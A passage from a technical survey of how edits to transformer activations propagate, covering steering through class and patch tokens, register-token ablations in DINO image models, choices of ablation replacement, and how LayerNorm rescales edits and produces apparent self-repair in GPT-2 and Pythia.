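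Indirect evidence suggests that global information in patches harms such tasks. When Ma and colleagues stopped the patches of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, from attending to the class token, its segmentation score on a standard set of photographs rose from 33.4 to 40.5 out of 100, with no retraining. But they removed a source of global information that the model had learned to use, whereas steering adds a vector, which might do more or less harm depending on its direction.

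Language generation offers a looser analogy. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) examined steering vectors that reduce false statements about images. Adding the same vector at every generated token changed the probabilities of many words that needed no correction. When annotations were used to steer more strongly at the words that needed correction, the effect was concentrated on those words.

When editing the last layer, a researcher can avoid the trade-off that averaging creates by adding the vector to the pooled average itself. The classifier then receives the same input as if the vector had been added to every patch, but the patches do not change. The trade-off still matters when the edit has to come earlier, for instance because a concept is easy to separate from others only in the middle layers.

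A class token has the opposite weakness, because the readout depends on a single vector. In the shuffling tests, a wrong class token at the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, even though all the patches were correct. DINOv2's readout protects against this by joining the class token to the average of the patches, but an edit can then affect the answer through both.

### Steering a class-token feature through the patches

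Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed class-token features in DINOv3 by editing its patch tokens. To see what each feature stood for, they used a separate decoder that turns the patch tokens back into an image. The decoder doesn't receive the class token, so editing the final class token would leave the image unchanged. Similarly, editing the final patch tokens has no effect on a classifier that reads only the class token.

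They trained one sparse autoencoder on the final class token and another on the patch tokens one layer earlier. To strengthen or weaken a class-token feature, they proceeded as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the feature with respect to each patch, which gives the direction in which a small push would raise the feature fastest.
2. Keep the smallest group of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the total gradient length.
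3. For a *dense* edit, push those patches along the gradient itself. For a *sparse* edit, find the K patch features that are both active in the image and influential on the target, and push along a weighted combination of their directions.
4. Run the last layer, decode the patches into an image, and feed the image back into DINOv3 to measure what changed.

Their selectivity score divides the change in the target feature by the average change in all the other class-token features:

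selectivity = |Δ target| / average |Δ other features|

A score of 1 means that the target changed no more than a typical other feature. The experiment covered 128 features, with five bird photographs for each. Sparse edits that combined more than 32 patch features were more selective than dense edits that changed the target by about the same amount. A third method, which used the average difference between images with high and low values of the feature, scored close to 1. Turner and colleagues built steering vectors from contrasting prompts in a similar way.

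The next table compares dense edits with sparse edits that used 256 patch features. The edit size is a percentage of the combined length of all the patch vectors.

| | Dense, 1% | Sparse, 1% | Dense, 3% | Sparse, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the edit | 140.8 | 140.8 | 422.4 | 422.4 |
| Change in the patches after the last layer | 4,163.9 | 441.5 | 16,024.6 | 1,575.9 |
| Change in the target feature inside the model | 180.9 | 50.7 | 342.5 | 99.8 |
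| Change in the target after decoding and re-encoding | 28.7 | 12.6 | −18.5 | 33.9 |

The one layer between the edit and the output multiplied the change from the dense edit by about 30 and the change from the sparse edit by three, so an edit's direction matters as well as its size and location. At 1%, the dense edit moved the target feature further, but the sparse edit moved it 2.6 times as far per unit of change in the patches. At 3%, the dense edit damaged the decoded image so badly that the target feature moved the wrong way.

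The selectivity score includes any errors the decoder introduces, and because it averages over about 4,000 other features, it can hide a large change in a few of them. Stronger positive edits were less selective. The experiment used one model with one arrangement of tokens, so it can't show whether a different readout would have helped.

If a classifier uses only the class token, a researcher doesn't need to edit the patches and could instead add the feature's direction to the final class token. This might still change other class-token features if their directions overlap with that one.

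### Resistance to attacks and noise

In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) found evidence that average pooling makes image models more robust to adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes. They trained the smallest DeiT model once with its usual class token and once with average pooling in its place. They then attacked both versions with FGSM, which calculates the pixel changes in one step, and PGD, a stronger attack that uses several steps.

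| Accuracy (%) | Class token | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| FGSM attack | 22.3 | 28.4 |
| PGD attack | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| Sketches | 20.3 | 20.2 |

The improvement was mostly against deliberate attacks. Results on sketches and other unusual images hardly changed, and the error score on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images fell only from 71.1 to 70.0.

This comparison is rare because it changes little besides the readout, but it measures resistance to attack rather than selectivity. A model resists an attack when its answer stays the same, while a selective edit has to change one answer and preserve others. A model that gave the same answer to every image would resist every attack, but nobody could steer it.

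The d/N formula doesn't explain the improvement either. An attack on the pixels can alter every patch, and the changes pass through all the layers before the readout averages them. Training with a different readout also changes the weights throughout the network, so the two models may differ well before the readout.

Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, tested how pooling handles input tokens that are irrelevant to the task, which is a different kind of disturbance. In one experiment, a transformer received 128 points and had to predict the center of the k points nearest to a marked one. Average pooling worked well when most points were relevant and badly when few were. The class token did slightly worse than averaging at every noise level. Attention pooling, with the marked point as the query, had the lowest error overall, about a tenth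 of the next lowest when between 3% and 25% of the points were relevant.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, accuracy was 55.6% with a class token, 59.6% with averaging and 61.2% with attention pooling using a query from the center of the image. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when the query came from a corner patch instead.

These figures describe how well a model learns to ignore irrelevant input during training. Brothers didn't test edits, but the figures suggest that attention pooling would also dampen an edit to a token with a low weight, unless the edit raises the token's score.

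### Last token or average in language models

*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that in most language models only the last token has access to the whole input, because tokens can't attend to later ones. An average includes many tokens that had access to only the beginning.

In a causal language model, an edit can affect only the edited token and the tokens after it. As with images, an edit d made to the last token after the last layer changes a last-token readout by d and an average over N tokens by d/N. In an earlier layer, an edit to the first word can spread to every later token and reach the average through all of them, while an edit to the last word can reach it only through that word's own token. This is one reason it matters which token in a prompt is steered.

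Most comparisons of the two readouts measure how well a model does a task, and the winner depends on the task:

- *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B. On predicting the next token, the last-token readout scored 91.0% and averaging 53.9%. On sorting banking questions by topic, averaging scored 85.4% and the last token 34.5%.
- *M3DR* (2025) measured how well a model based on Gemma 3 ranked documents in a search. The last-token version scored 49.3 out of 100 and the averaging version 35.9.
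- *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) measured Gemma 2's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Last-token and average pooling both beat attention pooling, though the paper warns that the small training sets may have put attention pooling, with its extra parameters, at a disadvantage.

*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) compared readouts for classifying patents with Llama-3.2-3B. On two datasets, reading from the last token gave F1 scores of 0.853 and 0.866, while averaging over tokens gave 0.864 and 0.851. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrong labels.

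A new class token at the start of the text scored only 0.301 and 0.000. Yousefiramandi and Cooney suggest that it had too little training to collect useful information, but its position is a simpler explanation. In a model where tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the first token receives nothing from the text, so its final vector is the same for every patent. A class token that works in an image model can therefore fail completely in a language model because of its position.

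None of these studies edited activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) comes closer, because it tests directions of the kind researchers use for steering. Averaging identified sentiment about as well as using the last token (the AUROC differences, 0.006 to 0.015, were not statistically significant). Max pooling, which in this test scored every token along the last token's direction and kept the highest score, did worse in every case. A direction that separates positive from negative text at the last token may therefore work less well at other positions. If so, adding it to every token, as an average-pooled model would require, could change some tokens in unintended ways.

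## Deleting register tokens in DINO image models

Most image models don't use register tokens in their readouts, so an edit to a register can change the answer only through attention. Replacing the four registers of a small DINOv3 model with zeros still lowers its classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, but replacing them with their average over many images gives 62.1%. Both edits remove everything the registers held about the particular image, so losing that information can't explain the drop.

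### Why researchers added registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) introduced registers to fix a defect in large image models. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors have a length between 0 and 100, but 2.37% are longer than 150. These outliers tend to occur in uniform background areas, where patches look much like their neighbors. They emerge around layer 15 of 40, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes tested.

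Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors and found that the outliers had lost much of their local information and gained information about the whole image. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. They named the type of aircraft in a photograph with 17.1% accuracy from an ordinary patch and 79.1% from an outlier.

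To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added registers, where the model could keep such information instead. The very long vectors disappeared from the patches and now occurred only among the registers. One register was enough, though they used four. In a large DINOv2 model, registers raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8% and a segmentation score from 46.6 to 47.9. The biggest gain was in locating objects without any labels, where the success rate on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. For OpenCLIP, the same rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

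These comparisons show that having registers can help a model, but not whether the model depends on what the registers contain for a particular image.

### Four replacements

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tests dependence on register content in DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four. Each model has 12 layers and comes in small (21 million parameters) and base (86 million) versions.

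The researchers replaced the registers after every layer. After a single replacement, later layers could have refilled the registers with information from the patches. They compared four replacements:

- *Zeros.*
- *Mean:* the register's average at that layer over 5,000 images.
- *Noise:* random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real register values at that layer.
- *Shuffle:* the registers of another image in the same batch, with a new random assignment at each layer.

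There were four tasks. In *classification*, a linear classifier predicts one of 1,000 categories from the final class token. *Retrieval* means taking one altered copy of a photograph and finding the other in a collection made from 2,000 photographs. *Correspondence* means matching patches that show the same spot in two altered copies of a photograph, and a match can be off by one patch. In *segmentation*, a linear classifier assigns each patch to one of 21 classes, and the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

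The table gives the results for the small models, with "v2" for DINOv2 with registers and "v3" for DINOv3. All the scores are percentages.

| Registers | Classification, v2 | Classification, v3 | Correspondence, v2 | Correspondence, v3 | Segmentation, v2 | Segmentation, v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 67.3 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
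| Mean | 67.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Shuffle | 67.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 78.6 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

Replacing the registers with zeros lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 points and its segmentation score by 30.9. No other replacement lowered any score in the table by more than 0.6 points. The base models showed the same pattern. Zeros lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.5 points and its segmentation score by 23.8, while the other replacements stayed within 1 point of the unedited model. The mean did not have to be precise, since averaging over 100 images instead of 5,000 changed classification accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

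These tasks therefore require a plausible vector in each register position, but it doesn't have to come from the same image. Parodi and colleagues report the gentler replacements only for these three tasks, so the evidence doesn't cover retrieval, though zeroing the registers of the small DINOv2 model lowered retrieval by only 0.6 points.

### What the zeros disrupt

A replacement could preserve performance because it changed nothing, so Parodi and colleagues compared the final patch vectors before and after each edit. In DINOv2, the three gentler replacements gave cosine similarities of 0.952 to 0.959, or an angle of about 17 or 18 degrees. Replacement with zeros gave 0.605, or about 53 degrees.

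In DINOv3, zeros had a similar effect (0.584), but the other replacements gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, a turn of less than 4 degrees. These replacements hardly changed the patches, so segmentation and correspondence would be expected to hold up. The check is more convincing for DINOv2, where the patches changed noticeably and the tasks still worked.

The researchers also measured how much each edit changed the attention weights, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. In the last layer of the small DINOv3 model, the divergence was 0.18 after zeroing and 0.001 after mean-substitution. The divergence after zeroing started at zero in the first layer and grew through the network.

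LayerNorm probably contributes to this damage. It subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset, so a vector of zeros becomes just the offset. All four registers therefore enter the next attention calculation with identical keys and values, whatever their normal roles. They also still receive attention, as a sink does when its key is set to zero, so the same wrong input reaches every other token.

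As a control, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four randomly chosen patches instead. Classification fell by at most 1.0 point in the small models and 2.3 in the base models, according to the paper's supplement. Zeroing is clearly more harmful in some positions than in others, but the random patches receive much less attention than the registers. In the last layer of the small DINOv3 model, the 196 patches share at most 71% of the class token's attention, so four random patches receive about 1.4% on average, compared with 29.1% for the four registers. Zeroing the four most attended patches would be a closer comparison.

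Zeroing registers one at a time is also misleading, because it understates their combined effect. In *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* (2026), an earlier account of the experiments, Parodi reports that the four separate losses in DINOv3 add up to only 7.0 points of classification, compared with 36.6 points when all four are zeroed together. When only one register is zero, the others may be able to supply most of what the later layers depend on.

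That account called the registers "load-bearing", described them as a scaffold for attention, and recommended including them when extracting features from a model. It already reported that mean-substitution preserved classification. The later paper added tests with noise and shuffling, extended the evaluation to correspondence and segmentation, and stated the weakness of zero-ablation in its title.

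The earlier account also reports that a probe could identify an image's category from DINOv3's third register with 50.1% accuracy. Yet giving the model another image's registers didn't lower its classification accuracy at all. As with the object patches in Huang and Chang's counting experiment, a probe could read information at a location even though the model's answer didn't depend on the information there.

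### Choosing a replacement

Researchers who study language models had already argued about what should replace an ablated activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, separates two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* removes information that the model needs about the input. *Spoofing* inserts something misleading, so the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

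To measure deletion alone, Li and Janson look for the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss when the component always outputs a

The loss here is the difference between the edited and unedited models' predictions. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement draws a constant each time, and an average of losses can't be lower than the lowest one. Any loss beyond the best constant's must therefore come from spoofing.

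Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, substituting the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as substituting zeros and 33.0% as much as substituting the mean. So even substituting the mean can make a component look about three times as important as it is.

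The same reasoning applies at least approximately to the registers, although Parodi and colleagues measured accuracy instead of this loss. The mean contains nothing about the particular image, so deletion can't reduce accuracy more than mean-substitution does. For classification with the small DINOv2 model, deletion explains at most 0.3 points of the 18.9-point drop from zeroing. For DINOv3, it explains none of the 36.6-point drop.

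Noise can also mislead a model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) used the same kind of sentence and compared two ways of corrupting the repeated name: adding strong random noise to the name's vector at the start of the network, and replacing the name with the other one from the sentence. The paper then observed a group of attention heads that copy the correct name into the answer.

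On normal sentences, those heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the swap, they attended to the name that had become the right answer and otherwise behaved as usual. After the noise, they put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the original activations in an earlier group of heads fully repaired the output after the swap, but recovered only about half of the lost performance after the noise. The noise had removed the name and also disrupted the mechanism.

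Yet noise did no harm to the registers, probably because Parodi and colleagues matched it to the real register values. Random values are harmless if they are in a range that later layers can handle, but Zhang and Nanda used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the word vectors.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer swapping activations between similar inputs, mainly because this lets a researcher choose which information to change. For example, replacing activations from "The Colosseum is in" with those from an Italian translation helps locate where the model represents the language, while using "The Louvre is in" helps locate where it represents the landmark. Swaps also tend to keep activations closer to the model's normal range than ablation does.

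But they also describe a case that a swap can miss. Suppose a model answers correctly if either component A or component B contains the right information. Corrupting only one of them has no effect because the other is intact, so a researcher who tested each one separately would conclude that neither mattered.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyzes this limit mathematically. In idealized networks with affine connections, editing one site at a time can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions in a broad class of possible interactions between two sites. With five sites, the figure is 71.4%.

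The registers could be such a case. If the class token or the patches contain the same information, the model may use the registers' content without needing it. Shuffling also gave each image registers from a different donor at every layer, so the misleading information may have been too inconsistent to point to any one wrong category. A harder test would take an image's registers from the same donor at every layer and edit the class token or patches at the same time.

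### Adding a register after training

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) gives separate evidence that a constant can perform much of a register's function. The researchers studied models trained without registers and traced the outlier patches to a few feed-forward neurons. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 had consistently high activations on these patches.

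Their method creates a register in a finished model, with no further training:

1. *Find the neurons.* Run the model on many images, find the outlier patches, and select the neurons with the highest average activation there. The researchers used 10 neurons for OpenCLIP and 45 for a large DINOv2 model.
2. *Add a token.* Append one extra token to the input, with all its values set to zero.
3. *Move the activations.* For each selected neuron, copy its highest activation into the new token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

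The new token then takes over as the outlier. Starting it at zero does no harm because the neurons soon write large values into it. Parodi and colleagues, by contrast, reset their registers to zero after every layer.

For the large DINOv2 model, this edit left ImageNet accuracy at 86.3% and raised a segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as a model trained with registers. Success at locating objects rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained with registers.

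Setting the neurons to zero without providing a new token reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. When Jiang and colleagues then gave each attention head one additional key and value, each averaged over 1,000 images, accuracy returned to 71.3%. The key and value were the same for every image, so this model needed something to attend to, even if it carried no information about the image. *Replacing the contents of attention sinks in image models* discusses what such tokens compute.

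An attacker can make CLIP misclassify an object by writing the name of another object on it. Outlier patches lose their local information, so Jiang and colleagues used the same neurons to move the outliers onto the patches showing the text. The attacks' success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text in the image (7.6%). The edit changed about 0.02% of the model's neurons.

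A constant might not replace everything that trained registers do. In a large DINOv2 model with four trained registers, Jiang and colleagues built a single token from the largest values in each dimension. Its contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the original four. Most of the effect remained, but some of it depended on more than the largest values.

### A task that needs the contents

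Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, found that an image's own registers do matter for reconstructing it. They trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from the final tokens of base-sized DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. The reconstructions were more accurate, particularly in overall color, when the decoder received the registers as well as the patches.

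They then kept the decoder and patches fixed and changed only the registers. Visual difference, where lower is better, was 0.104 with the image's own registers, 0.129 with the average registers, and 0.133 with registers predicted from the patches and then shuffled between images. Some of this gap may arise because the decoder had never received average or mismatched registers in training, but a decoder that received only patches also did worse.

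This is compatible with the result from Parodi and colleagues because the readout is different. Drexlin and colleagues' decoder receives the registers directly, while the classifiers in the earlier experiments received only the class token or the patches. Drexlin and colleagues write that registers "may thus be dispensable for classification, but not in general".

Their decoder also allows a fairly selective edit. They altered a photograph's colors, took the registers from the altered version, and combined them with the patches from the original. The reconstruction's average color moved toward that of the altered version. A classifier's output changed little, with its cosine similarity to the output for the original photograph falling from 0.929 to 0.924.

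### Zeroing the class token

Parodi and colleagues also zeroed the class token after every layer. Classification accuracy fell to 0.1% in all three models, but this was guaranteed because the classifier reads the class token. With that token zeroed, the classifier receives the same vector for every image and gives the same answer, which is right 0.1% of the time when there are 1,000 equally common categories. Mean-substitution gives 0.1% for the same reason. Neither result shows how the rest of the network uses the class token.

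Segmentation is more informative because its classifier uses only the patches. Zeroing the class token lowered the segmentation score by 37.1 points in the small DINOv2 model without registers, but by 0.7 points in the one with registers. There was a similar difference in matching points between real photographs of different objects, with losses of 22.9 and 0.5 points. In the base models, the segmentation losses were 25.9 points without registers and 0.0 with them.

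Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers keep the patches from depending on the class token. The evidence is stronger for the models with registers than for the one without, because replacing a token with zeros tends to exaggerate how much the patches depend on it. If zeroing the class token does little damage to the patches, they probably depend little on it.

The 37.1-point loss is harder to interpret. According to Parodi's earlier account, the class token receives 20–36% of the patches' attention in DINOv2 without registers. Zeroing it could disrupt the patches as zeroing registers does, even if the patches don't depend on its information about the image. Testing segmentation with an average class token instead of a zeroed one would settle this, but the researchers report that replacement only for classification.

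In small and base models with registers, even a drastic edit to the class token has almost no effect on tasks that use the patches. Comparing DINOv2 with and without registers is also one of the closest available tests of how a single architectural feature changes the effect of the same edit. But the two versions were trained separately, so registers may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Should models have registers?

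Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, argue against using registers in models that people want to interpret. Researchers often use the class token's attention to the patches as a map of which image areas led to the model's answer. Registers make these maps look cleaner, but Lappe and Giese found that the maps can be misleading in large models.

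In four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, they split the last attention layer's output for the class token into a part from the patches and a part from the registers. They then tested whether the same images were similar to one another in each part alone as in the full output.

In the small and base models, the patch part matched the full output almost perfectly. In the large and giant models it matched poorly, and in the giant model the register part matched better. For one photograph, the giant model's patch part was almost perpendicular to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092, even though the attention map looked clean. A researcher who used such a map to choose patches to edit could easily pick ones with little influence on the final class token.

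Lappe and Giese also explain why registers can look the same for every image even though they differ. In the giant model, the register with the longest vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. A few dimensions with very large values dominate that similarity. LayerNorm shrinks them before attention, so smaller differences between images can still have an effect.

Lappe and Giese's measurements don't conflict with those of Parodi and colleagues. Parodi and colleagues tested only small and base models, and Lappe and Giese found no separation between patches and global output at those sizes. The two groups also measured different things. Lappe and Giese measured how much of the class token's final update comes from the registers, while Parodi and colleagues measured whether the model can still do a task after its registers are replaced. A token can contribute a lot and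 still be replaceable if its contribution is nearly the same for every image.

Darcet and colleagues recommend registers because they improve the patches, and the class-token results suggest that registers also keep some edits from spreading. Lappe and Giese recommend leaving registers out so that the global output comes from the patches. Removing registers would not be enough, because in the giant DINOv2 model without them, the class token was already close to its final value before the last layer and so took little from the patches in that layer. Lappe and Giese therefore also want to remove the class token from the hidden layers and train the patches in a way that prevents outliers. A less drastic option is to block patches from attending to the class token.

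The most useful missing experiment for understanding edits is to shuffle the registers of the large and giant models. If those registers supply image-specific information that the class token can't get elsewhere, classification accuracy should fall sharply. If it doesn't, the result from the small models extends to the sizes for which Darcet and colleagues invented registers. Jiang and colleagues' constant key and value can't answer this question, because they tested it only on a base-sized OpenCLIP model.

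## Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Normalization divides each token's vector by a measure of its size, so changing one part of the vector rescales all the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) removed that division from all four sizes of the language model GPT-2, with a small loss of accuracy. Removing it made one standard way of calculating a component's effect exact. Researchers had also blamed LayerNorm for errors in linear estimates of an edit's effect, but those estimates became no more accurate without it.

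### How normalization spreads an edit

For a vector x of d numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with a learned gain γ and offset β, the formula for LayerNorm is

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √((1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)² + ε)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the offset:

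RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε)

Researchers can fold LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gain and offset into the neighboring weights, because those steps are linear apart from a constant. They can't fold in the division by the standard deviation, because the divisor depends on every coordinate of the input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes RMSNorm, once the gain is folded out, as projecting every vector onto a sphere of radius √d, which preserves the vector's direction but not its length.

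Suppose a token's activation h has length 100, and a researcher adds an edit e at right angles to it. The new length is √(|h|² + |e|²), so after normalization everything that was already in h shrinks by the factor

|h| / √(|h|² + |e|²)

| Length of the edit | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old content left after normalization | 99.5% | 89% | 71% | 45% | 24% |
| Edit, relative to the normalized length | 10% | 45% | 71% | 89% | 97% |

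The two rows don't add up to 100% because lengths at right angles combine by their squares. Doubling the edit from 200 to 400 strengthens the target by only 8 points but cuts what remained of everything else nearly in half.

All the old features shrink by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. The change still affects later layers, because attention and the feed-forward network are not linear. For example, if a researcher adds the vector of length 200 to every token, the old content shrinks to 45% of its original size in both the queries and the keys. The part of each attention score that came from old content then falls to 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of its original size.

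The same edit can have a much larger effect in one layer than in another. *Selective Steering* (2026) found that activation lengths in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grow rapidly in the early layers and again near the output. An edit of length 50 leaves 37% of the old content where the activation's length |h| is 20, and 99.5% where it is 500.

If the edit e is not at right angles to h, the new squared length is |h|² + 2(h · e) + |e|². An edit that points partly against h can therefore shorten the vector, and normalization then enlarges what remains. *Changing massive activations in language models* covers an extreme case, deleting one huge coordinate.

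### The linear approximation

For a very small edit, the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) gives a simpler formula. With the gain folded away, it is

RMSNorm(h + e) − RMSNorm(h) ≈ (√d/|h|) · [e − h(h · e)/|h|²]

The bracket contains the edit minus its part along h. Normalization removes that part because it only changes the length of h. The part at right angles to h remains, multiplied by √d/|h|.

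For an edit at right angles to h, the formula predicts no shrinkage of the old content, because it is a linear approximation and omits the square of the edit. The true loss is roughly |e|²/(2|h|²) when the edit is small. With |h| = 100, an edit of size 10 shrinks the old content by only 0.5%, which is reasonable to ignore, but an edit of size 200 shrinks it by 55%, which is far too much to leave out.

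*Readout is not Recovery* (2026) ranked the dimensions of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, by how much they matter for repairing the effects of a corrupted image. It used this Jacobian to check whether the final normalization had distorted the ranking. Carrying the directions back through the normalization left 94% of the top 500 dimensions unchanged, which suggests that the ranking was mostly sound. But the Jacobian is a derivative, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a large edit.

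### Normalizing before or after a computation

Models differ in where they put the division. In these formulas, F is either attention or the feed-forward network, and N is the normalization:

- GPT-2 and Llama: x′ = x + F(N(x))
- The original transformer: x′ = N(x + F(x))
- Gemma 2: x′ = x + N(F(N(x)))
- OLMo 2: x′ = x + N(F(x))

In GPT-2, an edit of length 200 increases the residual stream's length from 100 to 224, and the stream stays that long. Each later layer receives a normalized copy of the stream, so its output doesn't grow to match and makes up a smaller share of the stream than usual. A large edit therefore weakens the contributions of both earlier and later layers. The original transformer rescales the stream to its standard length after every step, so the outputs of later layers keep their normal weight.

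Gemma 2 also normalizes the output of F, so an edit can change the direction of that output but has little influence on its length. In OLMo 2, F receives the stream without normalization, so an edit at right angles to the old content doesn't shrink it at that point. But OLMo 2 also normalizes queries and keys, which can shrink old content in the attention scores. Some image models normalize class and patch tokens separately, which *Architectures changed to remove sinks and separate global from local information* discusses.

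*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses the term *layernorm blindness* for F's inability to detect the stream's length. This blindness alone is not enough to explain why layers in many language models partly undo what the previous layer added. The paper considers whether layers might add too much because they can't detect how long the stream is, but the same pattern appears in OLMo 2, and it is stronger in Gemma 2, where the extra normalization should make the length more predictable.

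### Self-repair through the final normalization

When researchers delete an attention head, the model's output often changes less than the head's own contribution would suggest. This is called *self-repair*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced part of it to the final normalization.

They measured effects on the *logit* of the correct next token, which is its score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A head's *direct effect* is the part of that logit that comes straight from the head's output, without passing through later layers. Self-repair is then

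self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The final normalization can cause this by itself. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so deleting it shortens the stream. The divisor falls from S to S′, and everything that remains grows by the factor S/S′. If no other component reacts, the result is

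Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

If the logit is 12, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27. The 2% change in the divisor offsets almost half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda tested this in Pythia-160M, a small language model whose attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel within each layer. Only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer, so any self-repair must happen in that normalization. They edited one such head across a million tokens and examined the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer. The normalization's divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 99% when they used its mean output, and on all of them when they used zeros. For another head in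 that layer, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token.

Across many layers of several models, they estimated that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They describe this as a rough indication. It covers only the 2% of tokens where each head matters most, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average. They note that the figure could partly mean that the repair is larger than the head's whole effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere the paper gives 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

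The word "repair" also overstates what this mechanism does. Enlarging every logit by the same factor makes the model more confident in its existing ranking of tokens, but it can't change which token ranks first or recover any information that the head supplied.

A later test suggests that normalization plays a smaller part when other heads can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deleted the heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name into the answer, and studied the backup heads that then become more important. When every LayerNorm kept its divisor from the undamaged run, the backup heads still showed 81% of their increase in importance, so normalization can explain only about a fifth of it. Freezing the divisors also made the backup heads easier to distinguish from other heads, raising the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.983.

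Other mechanisms could still be by-products of ordinary computation. Rushing and Nanda describe neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head adds. If the head adds x to a logit and the neuron responds with −0.7x, deleting the head removes both, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. They model a downstream component's effect as

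effect = own contribution + slope × strength of the upstream signal

The slope is the same with or without an ablation. In models from four families, 68 of the 81 downstream directions examined followed this rule. On this account, a counteracting effect that was always active has less to counteract after an ablation, and nothing responds to the damage itself.

Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm at its values from the unedited run or avoiding zero-ablation. Freezing makes sense for measuring what one head contributes, but it would wrongly predict how a steered model will behave in use, because LayerNorm's divisor changes in that model.

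### Fine-tuning the division away

Baroni and colleagues made the frozen divisor permanent. They replaced σ, which is different for every token, with a constant σ̄, the average over many tokens:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond recovery, so the researchers worked gradually:

1. Fine-tune the unchanged model for a few steps on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.
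2. Replace the LayerNorm before the first feed-forward network, fine-tune briefly, and continue layer by layer. In GPT-2 small, this meant one replacement every two steps.
3. Do the same for the LayerNorms that feed the queries and keys, and then for those that feed the values.
4. Replace the final LayerNorm and keep fine-tuning.

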